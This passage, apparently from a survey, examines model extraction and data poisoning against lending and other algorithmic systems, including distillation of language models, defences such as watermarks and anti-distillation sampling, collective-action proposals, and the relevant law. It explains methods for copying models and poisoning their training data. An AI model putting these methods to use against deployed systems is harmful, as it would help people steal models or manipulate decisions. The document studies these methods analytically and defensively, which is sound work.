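A limit on the number of queries works best for models that take many queries to copy. At 100 queries a day, one account would need almost three years to send the 108,200 queries that Tramèr and colleagues used on each neural network. The same account could copy the invented lender's formula on the first day, even with rounded scores. Someone with many accounts can get around the limit by dividing the queries among them, and the limit delays honest customers with large workloads.

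Proof of work requires a user's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read the answer to a query. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), the puzzles get harder as a user's queries reveal more about the model, which the paper measures with tools from differential privacy. The defence can multiply an attacker's computing effort by up to 100, while at most doubling an ordinary user's.

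This defence also depends on the attack being large. If a query normally takes a tenth of a second and the defence makes it take 100 times as long, 100,000 queries take more than eleven days, but the twenty extra queries against the lender take less than four minutes.

### Marking copies

A watermark may help an operator prove that its model was copied, though it doesn't prevent the copying. The operator trains its model to give odd answers to certain secret inputs, called triggers. If a suspect model gives the same odd answers, it probably learned them from the original.

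A copier trains on ordinary inputs, so the copy may never learn the original model's odd responses to trigger inputs. In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by repeatedly training a simulated copy of their own model, checking how well the copy responds to the triggers, and adjusting the original so that the next copy will respond better. In one test, the triggers were pictures of trucks with a learned pattern added, which the model classified as frogs.

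Copies trained on 50,000 labels from the CIFAR-10 model responded to 97.6% of the triggers, compared with 68.7% for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Two older watermarks survived in less than 4% of cases on both datasets, and the best earlier method that used rehearsal reached 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and 34.8% on CIFAR-100. The watermark lowered the original models' accuracy by about half a percentage point or less, and models trained independently hardly ever responded to the triggers. When Mei and colleagues trained a smaller model on the true answers as well as the target's, it responded to only 73.9% of the CIFAR-10 triggers, with wide variation between runs.

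Watermarks for language models usually bias the choice of words in a secret pattern. When Liu and colleagues trained student models on 1,000 watermarked answers, none of the three watermarks they tested left a reliable trace across different attacks. A copier can also rewrite the answers before training. Translating them into French and back weakened one watermark's trace, but reduced the student model's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

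Watermarks are mostly irrelevant when the people a model judges copy it. A formula with three numbers is too simple to contain the secret exception that would serve as a watermark, and a group that publishes its copy of a lending rule doesn't hide where it came from, so the lender doesn't need a watermark to trace it.

### Making outputs less useful for training

Operators of language models can also try to make their answers poor material for training copies. Liu and colleagues tested one method that alters the model's choice of words. It weakened copies trained by one attack but had little effect on those trained by two others. Another method, which rewrites the model's reasoning, weakened copies more consistently, but only modestly.

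*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to hinder distillation, the training of a student model on another model's answers, without lowering the quality of each answer. A language model's answer depends partly on a random seed, so fifty accounts that ask the same question normally get fifty different answers, and this variety helps the student model learn. The method groups questions by meaning, counts how many each account has asked in each group, and derives the seed from the group and the count. Every account's first question about quadratic equations, for example, gets the same seed, and every account's second question about them gets a different shared seed. A distiller with fifty accounts therefore gets many near-duplicate answers, while a person with one account notices no change because her own seeds still vary.

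| Test | Student model | Before training | After ordinary answers | After answers with shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
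| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students still kept between 56% and 81% of their improvement. The test also favoured the defence, because the distiller asked every question in ten different wordings. Diao and colleagues expect less protection against a distiller whose questions cover many subjects. They acknowledge that academic evaluators who use many accounts would also get less varied answers, and recommend that providers give these evaluators separate access. The method can't help a lender whose formula contains no randomness.

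### Leaving some cases undecided

An operator can abstain from deciding a case by sending it to manual review, asking for more documents or telling the person to try again later. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, asks which cases an operator should leave undecided if it can abstain on only a limited share of them and every decision it gives must be true.

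Suppose the lender's applicants all have an income of 3 and debts spread evenly from 0 to 10, so the debt limit is 2. The lender may leave 10% of them undecided. It can choose them at random (random abstention) or choose everyone with debts between 1.5 and 2.5 (boundary abstention).

Boundary abstention works better than random abstention against an applicant who knows the limit. If she repays just enough to bring her debts down to 2, the lender sends her to review. With random abstention, the lender approves her nine times out of ten, and two attempts give her a 99% chance of approval. In Gaikwad's model, gaming means getting approval within a set distance of the boundary, and boundary abstention makes this impossible if the undecided band is at least that wide. An applicant can still get past the band by paying off more debt, so in practice the measure makes gaming more expensive, as a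 stricter limit would.

An applicant who doesn't know the limit may benefit from the same rule. If the lender sends her to review at debts of 2.3, and she knows how wide the band is, she can work out that the limit is between 1.8 and 2.8. She would learn nothing about the limit if the lender abstained at random.

Gaikwad compares the number of queries an outsider needs to build a copy under each rule. Let ε be the share of cases the copy may get wrong, and a the share that the operator leaves undecided. The flexibility of the decision rule is d, its VC dimension, which for a linear rule is the number of features plus one, so 3 for the lender. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the numbers are:

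random abstention: d × θ × log(1/ε) / (1 − a)

boundary abstention: d × log(1/ε)

The disagreement coefficient θ measures how slowly labels alone narrow down the possible boundaries, and it lies between 1 and 1/ε. With d = 3, an allowed error of 1% and 10% of cases undecided, the formulas give roughly 2,200 queries for random abstention at the worst value of θ, and 20 for boundary abstention.

### When the difference disappears

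The two rules can protect about equally well against a copier. With only one feature, she can use labels to halve the interval at every step under either rule. The two also protect about equally well for linear rules when the cases follow a bell curve, an even spread or another log-concave distribution, since θ then stays small. The invented lender fits this description, so random abstention would give it little extra protection.

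Boundary abstention helps a copier only until her uncertainty is about as small as the band is wide, after which every query she makes comes back undecided. She could find the band's two edges, at 1.5 and 2.5, and take the midpoint, but Gaikwad doesn't rely on this because it fails if the operator applies the band only approximately. A band wide enough to stop gaming may therefore also limit how precise a copy can be. For some irregular curved boundaries, the fast search fails, and in simulations the number of queries grew roughly as d/√ε.

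The worst-case difference is also doubtful for an outsider who can choose her inputs freely. Gaikwad's fast search halves an interval with each label and can stop early if it gets an abstention. She could apparently run the same search under random abstention by repeating any undecided query, which would take about 22 queries instead of 20 if 10% came back undecided. The proof of the slow rate assumes that she encounters the decisive cases only as often as they occur naturally. That assumption fits applicants who pool their real decisions, but they can't run the fast search under either rule.

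An operator can also mix the two rules. If the lender uses each half the time, someone gaming the limit needs 2.2 attempts on average instead of 1.1, and a copier needs about 2.2 times as many queries as with boundary abstention alone. Gaikwad proves that no mixture is better than another against both gaming and copying. No one yet knows whether a rule that adapts to earlier queries could do better.

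### What the experiments measured

Gaikwad's experiments on copying used counterfactual explanations instead of abstentions. The targets were logistic regressions for seven tasks. In each task, one copier sent random inputs and received only labels, while another also received the nearest counterfactual for each input. The table shows the number of queries the first copier needed to reach 98% fidelity, divided by the number the second needed.

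| Task | Features | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 384 | 200 times |
| Toxic comments | 384 | 200 times |
| Questions that ask for a number | 384 | 40 times |
| Income, US census | 68 | More than 25 times |
| T-shirts and pullovers | 784 | About 10 times |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | About 5 times |
| Sports news | 384 | About 5 times |

The 200-fold saving is relative to random queries, although the paper's abstract describes it as an advantage over a published attack. Gaikwad tested a published attack, ActiveThief, only on the income task. After 200 queries, ActiveThief's copy was wrong in about 5.3% of cases, and the copy made with counterfactuals in about 1.8%. After 1,000 queries, the error rates were 0.6% and 0.1%.

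When a model abstains on inputs near its decision boundary, a copier learns only that the boundary is close, which is less than the point on the boundary that a counterfactual explanation provides. The experiments therefore show how much explanations reveal, but not how much these abstentions would help a copier.

A separate test on two of the tasks measured gaming by an attacker who knew the boundary and could make up to 50 queries. The attacker always succeeded when the operator abstained on a random 30% of cases, and never succeeded when the operator abstained near the boundary. The comparison is uneven because Gaikwad made the band around the boundary wide enough to cover about 90% of the test cases. A model that left that many applicants to manual review would be of little use to a lender.

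### Which measures affect applicants most

Query monitoring will rarely affect individual applicants. Khilar's monitors ignored accounts with fewer than ten queries a week, and an applicant may apply once a year. Monitoring is more of a problem for people who test a model on applicants' behalf, because an auditor who submits many applications that differ in one feature may look like a copier. In Khilar's experiments, honest groups that worked through a standard set of mathematics questions from three or ten accounts set off one of the monitors in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillers did. Slowing down flagged accounts would disrupt such work, so Khilar recommends that a person review each alarm before the operator acts.

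Under boundary abstention, people with borderline applications may wait weeks for a decision that others get at once. In return, an applicant with an income of 3 who is sent for review learns that her debts are close to the limit, provided she knows why the lender reviews cases. If she were refused, she would learn only that they are above it. The reviewer may also consider circumstances that the formula leaves out.

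Withholding information hurts applicants the most, because they can't make up for it with more queries. A competitor who loses access to confidence scores can instead query the model repeatedly to find where its decision changes. Applicants who pool the decisions they received can't choose the cases, so they need far more of them. OpenSCHUFA similarly lost its data source when SCHUFA reduced the information in its free reports.

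Gaikwad's results give operators a reason to withhold counterfactuals too, although a refused applicant may need only one. The large savings came from asking for explanations of hundreds or thousands of inputs. A lender could refuse to explain decisions about invented applications and still tell each real applicant what would have got her the loan.

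## Proposals for collective use, and the objections to them

An applicant who acts alone on what she learns from a copy of a lender's model changes only her own features, not the lender's rule. Several researchers propose that groups of affected people use attack methods to change the rule or to show that it treats people unfairly. Most of these proposals involve altering the data a model learns from, and only some need a copy of the model.

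### Protective Optimization Technologies

In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) define Protective Optimization Technologies as tools that let people counter a system's harmful effects from outside, without help from the company that runs it. Research on fairness in machine learning usually expects the company to repair its own model. Kulynych and colleagues object that the company may know too little about the harm, or may profit from it. A fair model can also do damage, as when a ride-hailing service pays all its drivers equally badly.

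They list 17 existing examples. In one, Uber drivers switched off their apps at the same time so that the apparent shortage pushed up fares. The drivers didn't need a copy of Uber's pricing model because they only had to know that fares rise when drivers are scarce. In another, job applicants used a service called Jobscan to edit their résumés for automated screening.

To design new tools, Kulynych and colleagues set up a two-level optimization problem. The operator chooses the parameters that suit it best given the system's inputs. The group looks for changes to those inputs that require few resources and lead the operator to choose parameters that are better for the group. To predict how the operator will react, the group needs some kind of model of the system.

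That model can be very simple. In one case study, a town wants to stop the navigation app Waze from sending highway traffic through its streets. Kulynych and colleagues didn't know how Waze chooses routes, so they assumed it picks the faster route and did not test this against the app. They calculated which streets to slow down. In Leonia, New Jersey, Waze would start diverting drivers when highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles per hour. If the town could make chosen streets take up to 75% longer, Waze would not divert drivers until highway traffic slowed to 19 miles per hour. Residents would have slower journeys too, and the traffic might move to the next town.

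### The credit-scoring experiment

The second case study is about a bank that wrongly refuses loans to people with little money in their accounts. Better-placed volunteers take out loans and repay them, so that the bank's next model learns from these loans and wrongly refuses fewer people in the target group. Attackers call this poisoning and normally use it to make a model worse.

Kulynych and colleagues simulated the bank with a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, of which 70% ended in repayment. They trained a logistic regression on 800 of them, and it was right about 75.5% of the rest. They chose the volunteers' loans as follows:

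1. Take repaid loans from people outside the target group, and generate variants by changing the details that an applicant could alter.
2. Add each variant to the bank's data, retrain the model, and measure how much the result helps the people it had wrongly refused. Count changes to other people's decisions as a cost.
3. Assemble the best set of up to ten loans, using only applications that the bank's current model would approve.

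Ten loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced the number of wrongful refusals in the target group by nine. When other customers also took out loans before the bank retrained, the reduction was seven. On average, the number of wrongful refusals among everyone else didn't change. But the bank also approved more people who would default, and the number of these approvals rose sharply from the seventh loan, when the added loans began to change how much weight the model gave to a loan's purpose.

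A copy of the bank's current rule would help only with the third step, knowing which applications the bank would approve. It wouldn't show how ten more loans would change the rule. Someone who extracts the invented lender's weights of 1 and −0.5 can't tell whether they come from 800 past loans or a million, and ten new loans would change the weights far more in the first case. Kulynych and colleagues instead assume that the group has the bank's training data and can obtain retrained models. They defend this by arguing that poisoning often still works when the attacker plans it on a different model and dataset, especially if the models are simple, but their credit experiment doesn't test this.

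The experiment also uses information that no real group would have. The German data records who repaid, so the researchers could identify the people whom their simulated bank wrongly refused. A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and neither would the volunteers. The calculation leaves out the interest the volunteers would pay.

Kulynych and colleagues also question whether getting more poor people approved for loans would help them. Lenders charge riskier borrowers more, so easier access to credit may cause these borrowers to lose what little they own, a pattern known as predatory inclusion.

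### Changing the training data as a group

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, work out how large a group must change its data to influence a model. In their main example, members add an unusual mark to their data so that the model learns to link the mark to a favourable label.

Suppose that 0.1% of ordinary résumés on a job platform contain a certain rare dash. A group that makes up 1% of users adds the dash to its résumés and labels them "database administrator". Among 100,000 résumés, 1,000 from members and 99 from other people then contain the dash, so a well-trained model will treat it as a sign of a database administrator. If α is the group's share of the data and ξ is the share of ordinary cases that already carry the mark, a model that learns perfectly from the data will give the desired label to at least this share of people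 who add the mark:

1 − ξ × (1 − α)/α

With these numbers, the share is about 90%. The guarantee is weaker for a model that learns less well. Hardt and colleagues corrected this part of the analysis in 2024.

The experiments involved training a language model more than 2,000 times to tag freelancers' résumés with IT skills, using 25,000 résumés as training data. When members of the collective could change both the text and the labels, fewer than 125 altered résumés were enough to control the model's output. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés with the target skill, or 1% to 5% of all the data. Even then, the model listed the skill among its predictions but did not reliably put it first.

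A loan applicant can't choose her label, because it records whether she repaid. She is closer to the group that can change only its text, and most lenders accept only a few fixed fields, which leaves little room for an unusual mark. The method needs no copy of the target model. If members instead wanted to make a model ignore a feature such as age, they would need to know the most likely outcome given a person's other features, which they could estimate from pooled records.

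*Online Algorithmic Recourse by Collective Action* (Creager and Zemel, 2021) applies the same principle to helping one person. In its example, a school district uses a model, retrained every year, to assign pupils to two high schools. The model favours pupils with many extracurricular activities for the better-equipped school. If the pupils already there under-report their activities, the model stops relying on this feature, and able pupils from the other neighbourhood can get in.

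In experiments on flower measurements and handwritten digits, such joint changes moved the model's answer for one case further than changing that case alone could, with the same limit on the change to each case. But the joint changes involved all the training data, 150 flowers in one test and 60,000 digits in the other, so the total effort was far greater. Creager and Zemel also assume that the group knows the formula used to measure the model's errors. If it doesn't, they suggest planning the changes on substitute models trained on public data. A copy of the deployed model could help with this planning.

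| Proposal | What the group changes | Use of a copy | Size in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulynych and colleagues, credit | Takes out and repays loans | Predicting which loans the bank will approve | 10 loans, 1.25% of the data |
| Hardt and colleagues, text and labels | Adds a mark and a chosen label | None | Under 0.5% of the data |
| Hardt and colleagues, text only | Adds a mark | None | 1% to 5% of the data |
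| Creager and Zemel | Everyone shifts their features | Planning the changes if the model's details are secret | All of the data |

Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that reached nearly 100% of its goal alone could fall to nearly 25% when a second group acted on the same model. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues point out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) that real campaigns often split into several groups that share a broad aim. They derive limits on success that each group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

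Recruiting members is a further problem. Hardt and colleagues compare the benefit of joining with the benefit of letting others do the work. If success is worth S to a member, joining costs c, and outsiders still receive a share γ of the benefit, a self-interested person joins only if

S > c/(1 − γ)

If joining costs 0.1 and outsiders get 80% of the benefit, S has to be above 0.5. A copy published on the internet gives outsiders all the benefit, so γ is 1 and a purely self-interested person would not contribute at any level of success. A campaign that publishes its copy therefore depends on people who care about the cause, as OpenSCHUFA did. A campaign could instead reserve the copy for contributors, but that would exclude people who have no records to contribute.

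### A copy as evidence of discrimination

In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) make the most direct case for extraction. They argue that security researchers call anyone who interferes with a model an attacker, although that person may be a protester avoiding face recognition or an academic studying bias. They write that retrieving a lender's secret model may be one of the only ways to find out whether it uses race or gender. They discuss this under model inversion, which usually means recovering private data from a model, but retrieving the model itself is extraction.

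If the invented lender's form also asked for gender, an outsider with confidence scores could find the weight given to gender with a fourth query. A nonzero weight would show that the lender treats otherwise identical men and women differently. If the form doesn't ask for gender, the rule may still disadvantage women through other features, such as part-time work. To measure this, the outsider has to run the copy on data about real men and women. Baltz and colleagues found that copies with similar overall fidelity can distribute their errors differently between racial groups, so a gap in the copy's decisions may not exist in the lender's.

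An auditor who can submit invented applications may not need a copy of the model, because she can send pairs that differ only in gender and compare the answers. A copy is more useful when she has only past decisions, or when she wants to check many combinations of features with few queries.

### Four tests for a tool of resistance

Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Technologies of Resistance to AI*, propose four tests for tools meant to give people control over systems that judge them: who has to consent to the tool's use, who has the skill to use it, whether it works in time, and what risks it brings. They rate attacks that fool a model with altered inputs highly on most of these tests because the harmed person can act alone, immediately, and at a risk smaller than the harm, though she often lacks the expertise.

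They don't rate model extraction, which would score differently. An outsider can send free queries only if the operator offers an interface, so the operator can block this kind of copying. Pooling real decisions needs consent only from the people who received them. But an operator can still make the records less useful, as SCHUFA did when it cut the information in its free reports.

The skill required depends on the model. Someone who remembers school algebra can solve for a rule with three parameters, while copying a neural network takes a specialist. Specialists can package their methods for others to use. Agnew and colleagues give the example of Glaze, a program that lets artists alter their images so that image generators can't learn their style. But someone has to copy each lender's rule separately, and again whenever it changes, so a group would need continuing help.

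Extraction is slow when it relies on pooled decisions. OpenSCHUFA took most of a year to produce an analysis and never found the scoring formula. An analysis that takes this long would come too late for someone who has just been refused a loan, though it might help later applicants.

The risks also go beyond those of altering an input. Test applications can lower an applicant's credit score, shared records can expose private information, and a copy of the model that is slightly too lenient can lead many people to spend money for nothing. Agnew and colleagues expect retaliation to be more likely when whole communities use a tool than when individuals do.

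They also prefer tools that work only for people in a particular position, such as those who supply a model's training data. A pool of real decisions gives applicants this kind of advantage because they hold the records, but an open interface does not, because a competitor or a fraudster can query it just as well.

### What affected people have done so far

*Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collects 96 documented cases of people responding to harmful algorithms and sorts the responses into nine types. These include legal action, publicity, sabotage, withholding data and supplying false data, but not copying a model.

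Users of the hotel site Booking.com came fairly close to collective extraction. They noticed that the overall ratings calculated from their scores were higher than they had intended, and found that the site would not give a rating below 2.5 however low those scores were. This feature of the rule meant they couldn't get the rating they wanted by changing their scores, so some explained the problem in the text of their reviews instead.

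Other groups got decisions changed without copying a model. Twitter users tested the site's image-cropping tool for racial bias and publicized what they found, and Twitter changed how it used the tool. After students and teachers protested against A-level grades set by an algorithm, the authorities used teachers' grades instead. Uber and Lyft drivers raised fares by switching off their apps at the same time, although DeVrio and colleagues note that ride-hailing companies have continued to set pay in discriminatory ways.

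*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) points to a growing list of collective efforts, several of them by gig workers and artists. No group appears to have publicly extracted a deployed model and then used the copy to change decisions about its members. This is only weak evidence that extraction doesn't work, because a successful group might keep quiet to avoid prompting the operator to change its rule. But without such an example, the case for extraction rests on experiments and on campaigns that used other methods.

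### Gaming and real improvement

Operators object that a copy of the model helps people game the rule. For example, a lender might refuse two applicants who each have an income of 3 and debts of 4. Both learn from a copy that they need to reduce their debts to 2. One repays 2 from her earnings. The other repays 2 with a loan from her sister, which doesn't appear on her credit report. Their applications now look the same to the lender, but the second applicant still owes 4.

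If many people use a copy of the model as the second applicant did, more borrowers with reported debts of 2 will default. The lender will then lower its limit and refuse applicants who really do have debts of 2 and never tried to influence the decision.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this loss as "social burden", the average cost of getting approved for people who deserve approval. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, an operator can't gain accuracy by guarding against gaming without increasing this burden.

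In the earlier lending example, if the limit is 6, deserving applicants, who start with debts below 6, pay nothing to qualify, but people with debts between 6 and 10, who would default, also get loans. If the limit is 2, the lender makes no mistakes, but deserving applicants with debts between 2 and 6 have to pay to qualify. If debts are spread evenly, the average deserving applicant then pays about 0.67, a third of what the loan is worth to her.

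Milli and colleagues accept that operators may guard against gaming, but argue that they should consider the burden on applicants when deciding how strict to be. An operator can set its cutoff anywhere between ignoring gaming and guarding against it fully. An aid agency, for example, may accept some false claims after a disaster to spare victims from having to prove their need.

The example assumes that paying off debts doesn't make anyone more likely to repay a loan. If it does, people who reduce their debts from 10 to 6 may become good borrowers, and a limit of 6 would then be accurate. The objection is therefore strongest for features that people can change without becoming more likely to repay, such as the number of open credit lines, and weaker for debts that the lender can verify in full.

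Keeping the rule secret doesn't necessarily prevent this harm, because people respond to what they believe about the rule, and secrecy can harm deserving applicants. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies a model in which operators withhold advice on how to qualify and people can either improve their features or manipulate them. It proposes subsidizing improvement. For example, a lender or charity could help people repay their debts, which makes repayment cheaper without making it cheaper to hide debts. More people then choose to improve, and under certain assumptions about costs the operator gains as well. Large enough subsidies also narrow the gap between groups in how many people improve.

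### Who can afford to use a copy

Two applicants with the same copy of a model may not be equally able to act on it. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study an operator that applies one rule to two groups, one of which can change its features more easily. They show that the operator's best rule wrongly admits some members of that group and wrongly excludes some members of the other.

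Suppose that repaying a thousand is a burden of 0.5 for well-off applicants, as before, but a burden of 1 for poorer ones, because they have to give up necessities. Approval is worth 2 to everyone, so well-off applicants can reduce their debts by up to 4 and poorer ones by up to 2. Applicants in either group would repay a loan if they started with debts below 6. If the lender sets its limit at 3, it approves well-off people who started with debts of up to 7, some of whom will default. It also refuses poorer people who started with debts between 5 and 6, although they would repay. A limit of 2 removes the first mistake but makes the second worse, and a limit of 4 does the opposite.

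A free copy can reduce this inequality without eliminating it. If only well-off applicants learn the limit of 3, perhaps from a paid adviser, poorer people get loans only if their debts are already 3 or less. With a copy, those with debts of up to 5 can qualify. The benefit depends largely on whether the copy reaches people who would not otherwise learn the limit. Milli and colleagues mention romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations, which did not help authors outside those groups.

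The operator's reaction can also burden some groups more than others. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When a lender raises its required score to guard against gaming, creditworthy black applicants must therefore raise their scores by more, on average, than creditworthy white applicants. This gap in burden grew with the threshold for every cost per point that the researchers tried. The scores and repayments are real, but the researchers assumed the costs and made them the same for both groups. If raising a score is harder for black applicants, for instance because of lower wages, the true gap would be larger.

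Subsidies can backfire when they pay for gaming the model instead of real improvement. Hu and colleagues found cases in which helping the disadvantaged group change its features led the operator to adopt a rule that benefited the operator but left both groups worse off. *To Give or Not to Give?* reaches a more hopeful result because its subsidies lower only the cost of real improvement. A group that shares a copy of the model would therefore do better to help people repay their debts than to help them make those debts look better.

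### Fraudsters and other unintended users

Anyone can use a published copy of a model, including people who never intend to repay a loan. Agnew and colleagues accept that tools of resistance carry this risk, and they call the possibility of resisting even beneficial systems "a feature, not a bug". They argue that powerful actors already have stronger means of getting what they want, and that an operator needs broad consent to run a system everyone can resist.

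That answer is more convincing for face recognition at a protest than for lending. A person who avoids a camera may harm nobody, but a fraudster who gets a loan leaves the lender with a loss, which other borrowers may have to cover through higher interest rates. Fraudsters can also act on what a copied model reveals more easily than honest applicants can, because lying about income is easier than raising it.

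How much a copy adds to fraud depends on what the lender verifies. If it checks debts with a credit bureau and income with an employer, knowing the limit doesn't help someone fake the figures. If it accepts whatever people write on the form, a fraudster can claim a very high income and hardly needs to know the limit. The danger is greatest between these cases, when large lies attract attention and small ones pass, because a copy shows the smallest lie that would get a loan approved. A group could reduce this risk by publishing advice only on features that the lender verifies, or by publishing evidence of unfair treatment without the formula.

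### When the operator retrains

Retraining is necessary for some of the proposals and can undermine others. Hardt and colleagues' résumé writers and Kulynych and colleagues' volunteers depend on it, since their altered data has no effect until the operator fits a new model. For a group that relies on a copy of the model, retraining can make the copy wrong, and the group's own success may be the cause. If everyone brings their debts down to just under the limit, debts no longer help the lender tell good borrowers from bad ones, so the next model will give them less weight and rely on something else.

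The operator may also collect more data. Albert and colleagues describe a state that uses face recognition against protesters. When the protesters put on masks, the state adopts software that can recognize masked faces. The protesters try special clothing and then printed glasses, and eventually the state identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. A lender that no longer trusted reported debts might similarly demand access to applicants' bank transactions. Applicants who had never used a copy would have to grant that access too.

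When Kulynych and colleagues proposed their tools, they warned that if several groups competed, those with the most knowledge and resources would deploy the most effective tools, and the people who most needed protection might achieve nothing.

### From evasion to audit

Kulynych, in the 2025 talk *Who Owns Robustness?*, argues that a system's owner has a structural advantage over the people it judges. The owner sees all the data, decides when to retrain, and can change what it collects. Kulynych therefore recommends using the same technical tools to audit systems instead of evading them. Such audits could detect when a credit-scoring system will refuse an applicant whatever she does, or when a model for allocating organ transplants fails to give a patient priority however much her health deteriorates.

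Anyone with a copy of the invented lender's rule can easily do the credit check. An applicant with an income of 1.5 and no debts has a score of −0.5. If she can't raise her income, perhaps because she lives on a fixed pension, no change to her debts will get her a loan. The same is true of everyone whose income is fixed below 2. An adviser could tell them not to waste money on trying to qualify, and campaigners could ask the lender to justify a rule that excludes them.

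This use avoids several of the objections. It doesn't require anyone to change her features, so it can't lead the lender to approve people who will default. If the lender retrains the model, the finding is still evidence of how it treated people under the old rule. The copy still has to be accurate for the people concerned. A copy with a constant of −1.4 instead of −2 would wrongly suggest that the pensioner could qualify, so auditors would need to check the result against real decisions.

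Auditing also lacks the independence that made the original proposals attractive. It does worse than fooling a model by Agnew and colleagues' criteria, because it takes longer and someone other than the harmed person has to act on the findings. Twitter's users persuaded the company to change its image cropping, but Elon Musk disbanded its AI ethics team after taking over.

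## What the law allows

An applicant who wants to use a copy of a lender's model might query the lender's service, build the copy, share it, and change her own finances or what she writes about them. Different laws apply to each step. Her queries may break a contract without being a crime, or she may build a copy lawfully and then commit fraud with it. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a statute written for model extraction. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) notes that even distillation by foreign competitors is not explicitly illegal under American law. Operators therefore rely on contracts and on older, more general statutes.

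### Querying the service

The terms of many online services ban automated queries, false accounts or the use of answers to build another model. A user who accepts these terms and breaks them may owe damages. In 2022, a US appeals court doubted that the data company hiQ Labs had broken computer-misuse law by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

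Criminal liability is harder to establish. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-misuse statute, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, however improper his reason. Under that ruling, a person exceeds authorized access only by entering a part of the system that is off limits to them. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can put a part of the system off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too.

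The research in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) was closer to an audit of a lender. Researchers planned to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test for discrimination, although the sites' terms banned false information. A federal district court in Washington concluded that breaking a consumer website's terms would not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on unauthorized access, and dismissed the case as moot. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, and it doesn't protect someone who uses a stolen password. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

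The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize intentionally accessing a system without right by getting past a security measure. Under its recitals, breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. National laws can differ in their details.

Submitting made-up figures as a real application carries a separate risk because it is a false statement to a lender, even if the sender only wants to see the answer. Entering them in a lender's public calculator for hypothetical incomes and debts deceives nobody.

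### Building the copy

A lender's formula can be a trade secret if the lender takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and the secrecy has economic value. But the US Defend Trade Secrets Act prohibits acquiring a secret only when the means are improper, such as theft, bribery or misrepresentation, and it expressly excludes reverse engineering from improper means. An applicant who answers the lender's questions honestly and works out the formula from the results therefore has a strong defence, at least where no contract forbids reverse engineering.

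The scale and method of querying can weaken that defence. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, competitors of an insurance-quote company used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from its website. Although anyone could lawfully ask for a single quote, an appeals court held in 2020 that taking so many by bot could be an improper means, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation. An attack that sends millions of queries to a neural network could resemble what the bot did, but three queries to the invented lender look very different.

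US courts often enforce contracts that ban reverse engineering. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld damages for breach of contract against a company that had broken such a ban in a software licence. But breaking a ban doesn't necessarily make reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, and in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that it didn't under that state's statute. The difference matters because trade-secret remedies can include an order against using or publishing a copied model, and can reach people who never accepted the contract.

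The EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits people to learn a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is publicly available, or one they lawfully possess if they have no valid duty to limit what they acquire. The recitals allow contracts to exclude reverse engineering, though other laws can restrict such contracts. The EU's software directive, for example, voids terms that stop a lawful user of a program from observing and testing how it works. The Court of Justice applied that rule in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) to a company that had licensed a copy of the software. An outsider who only queries a remote service has no copy of its program, so she may not have the same protection.

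The law is simpler for applicants who pool their decision letters. They don't need to query the lender beyond their own applications, and ordinary customers rarely promise to keep a refusal secret.

### Sharing the copy

If the group built its copy lawfully, trade-secret law generally allows it to publish the result. But if a member got the formula from an employee who had promised secrecy, others who know this can be liable for using or publishing it. The EU directive also covers people who ought to have known.

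Trade secret law has exceptions for exposing wrongdoing. The EU directive protects someone who reveals misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. That could help a group whose copy of a lender's model shows that the lender discriminates by gender. The narrower US exception protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It gives no general permission to publish.

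A group that collects its members' loan decisions in the EU to build a copy of a model will usually be responsible for those records under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It needs a lawful basis for using them, such as the members' consent, and must keep them secure. Publishing the records could expose every member's finances, although publishing only the copy's three weights reveals little about anyone.

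### Changing one's finances, or lying about them

Repaying a debt to qualify for a loan is lawful, even if the applicant learned the required amount from a copy of the lender's model. No general rule makes it an offence to understand a lender's criteria. The applicant reports her debts correctly, and the lender can still judge them differently.

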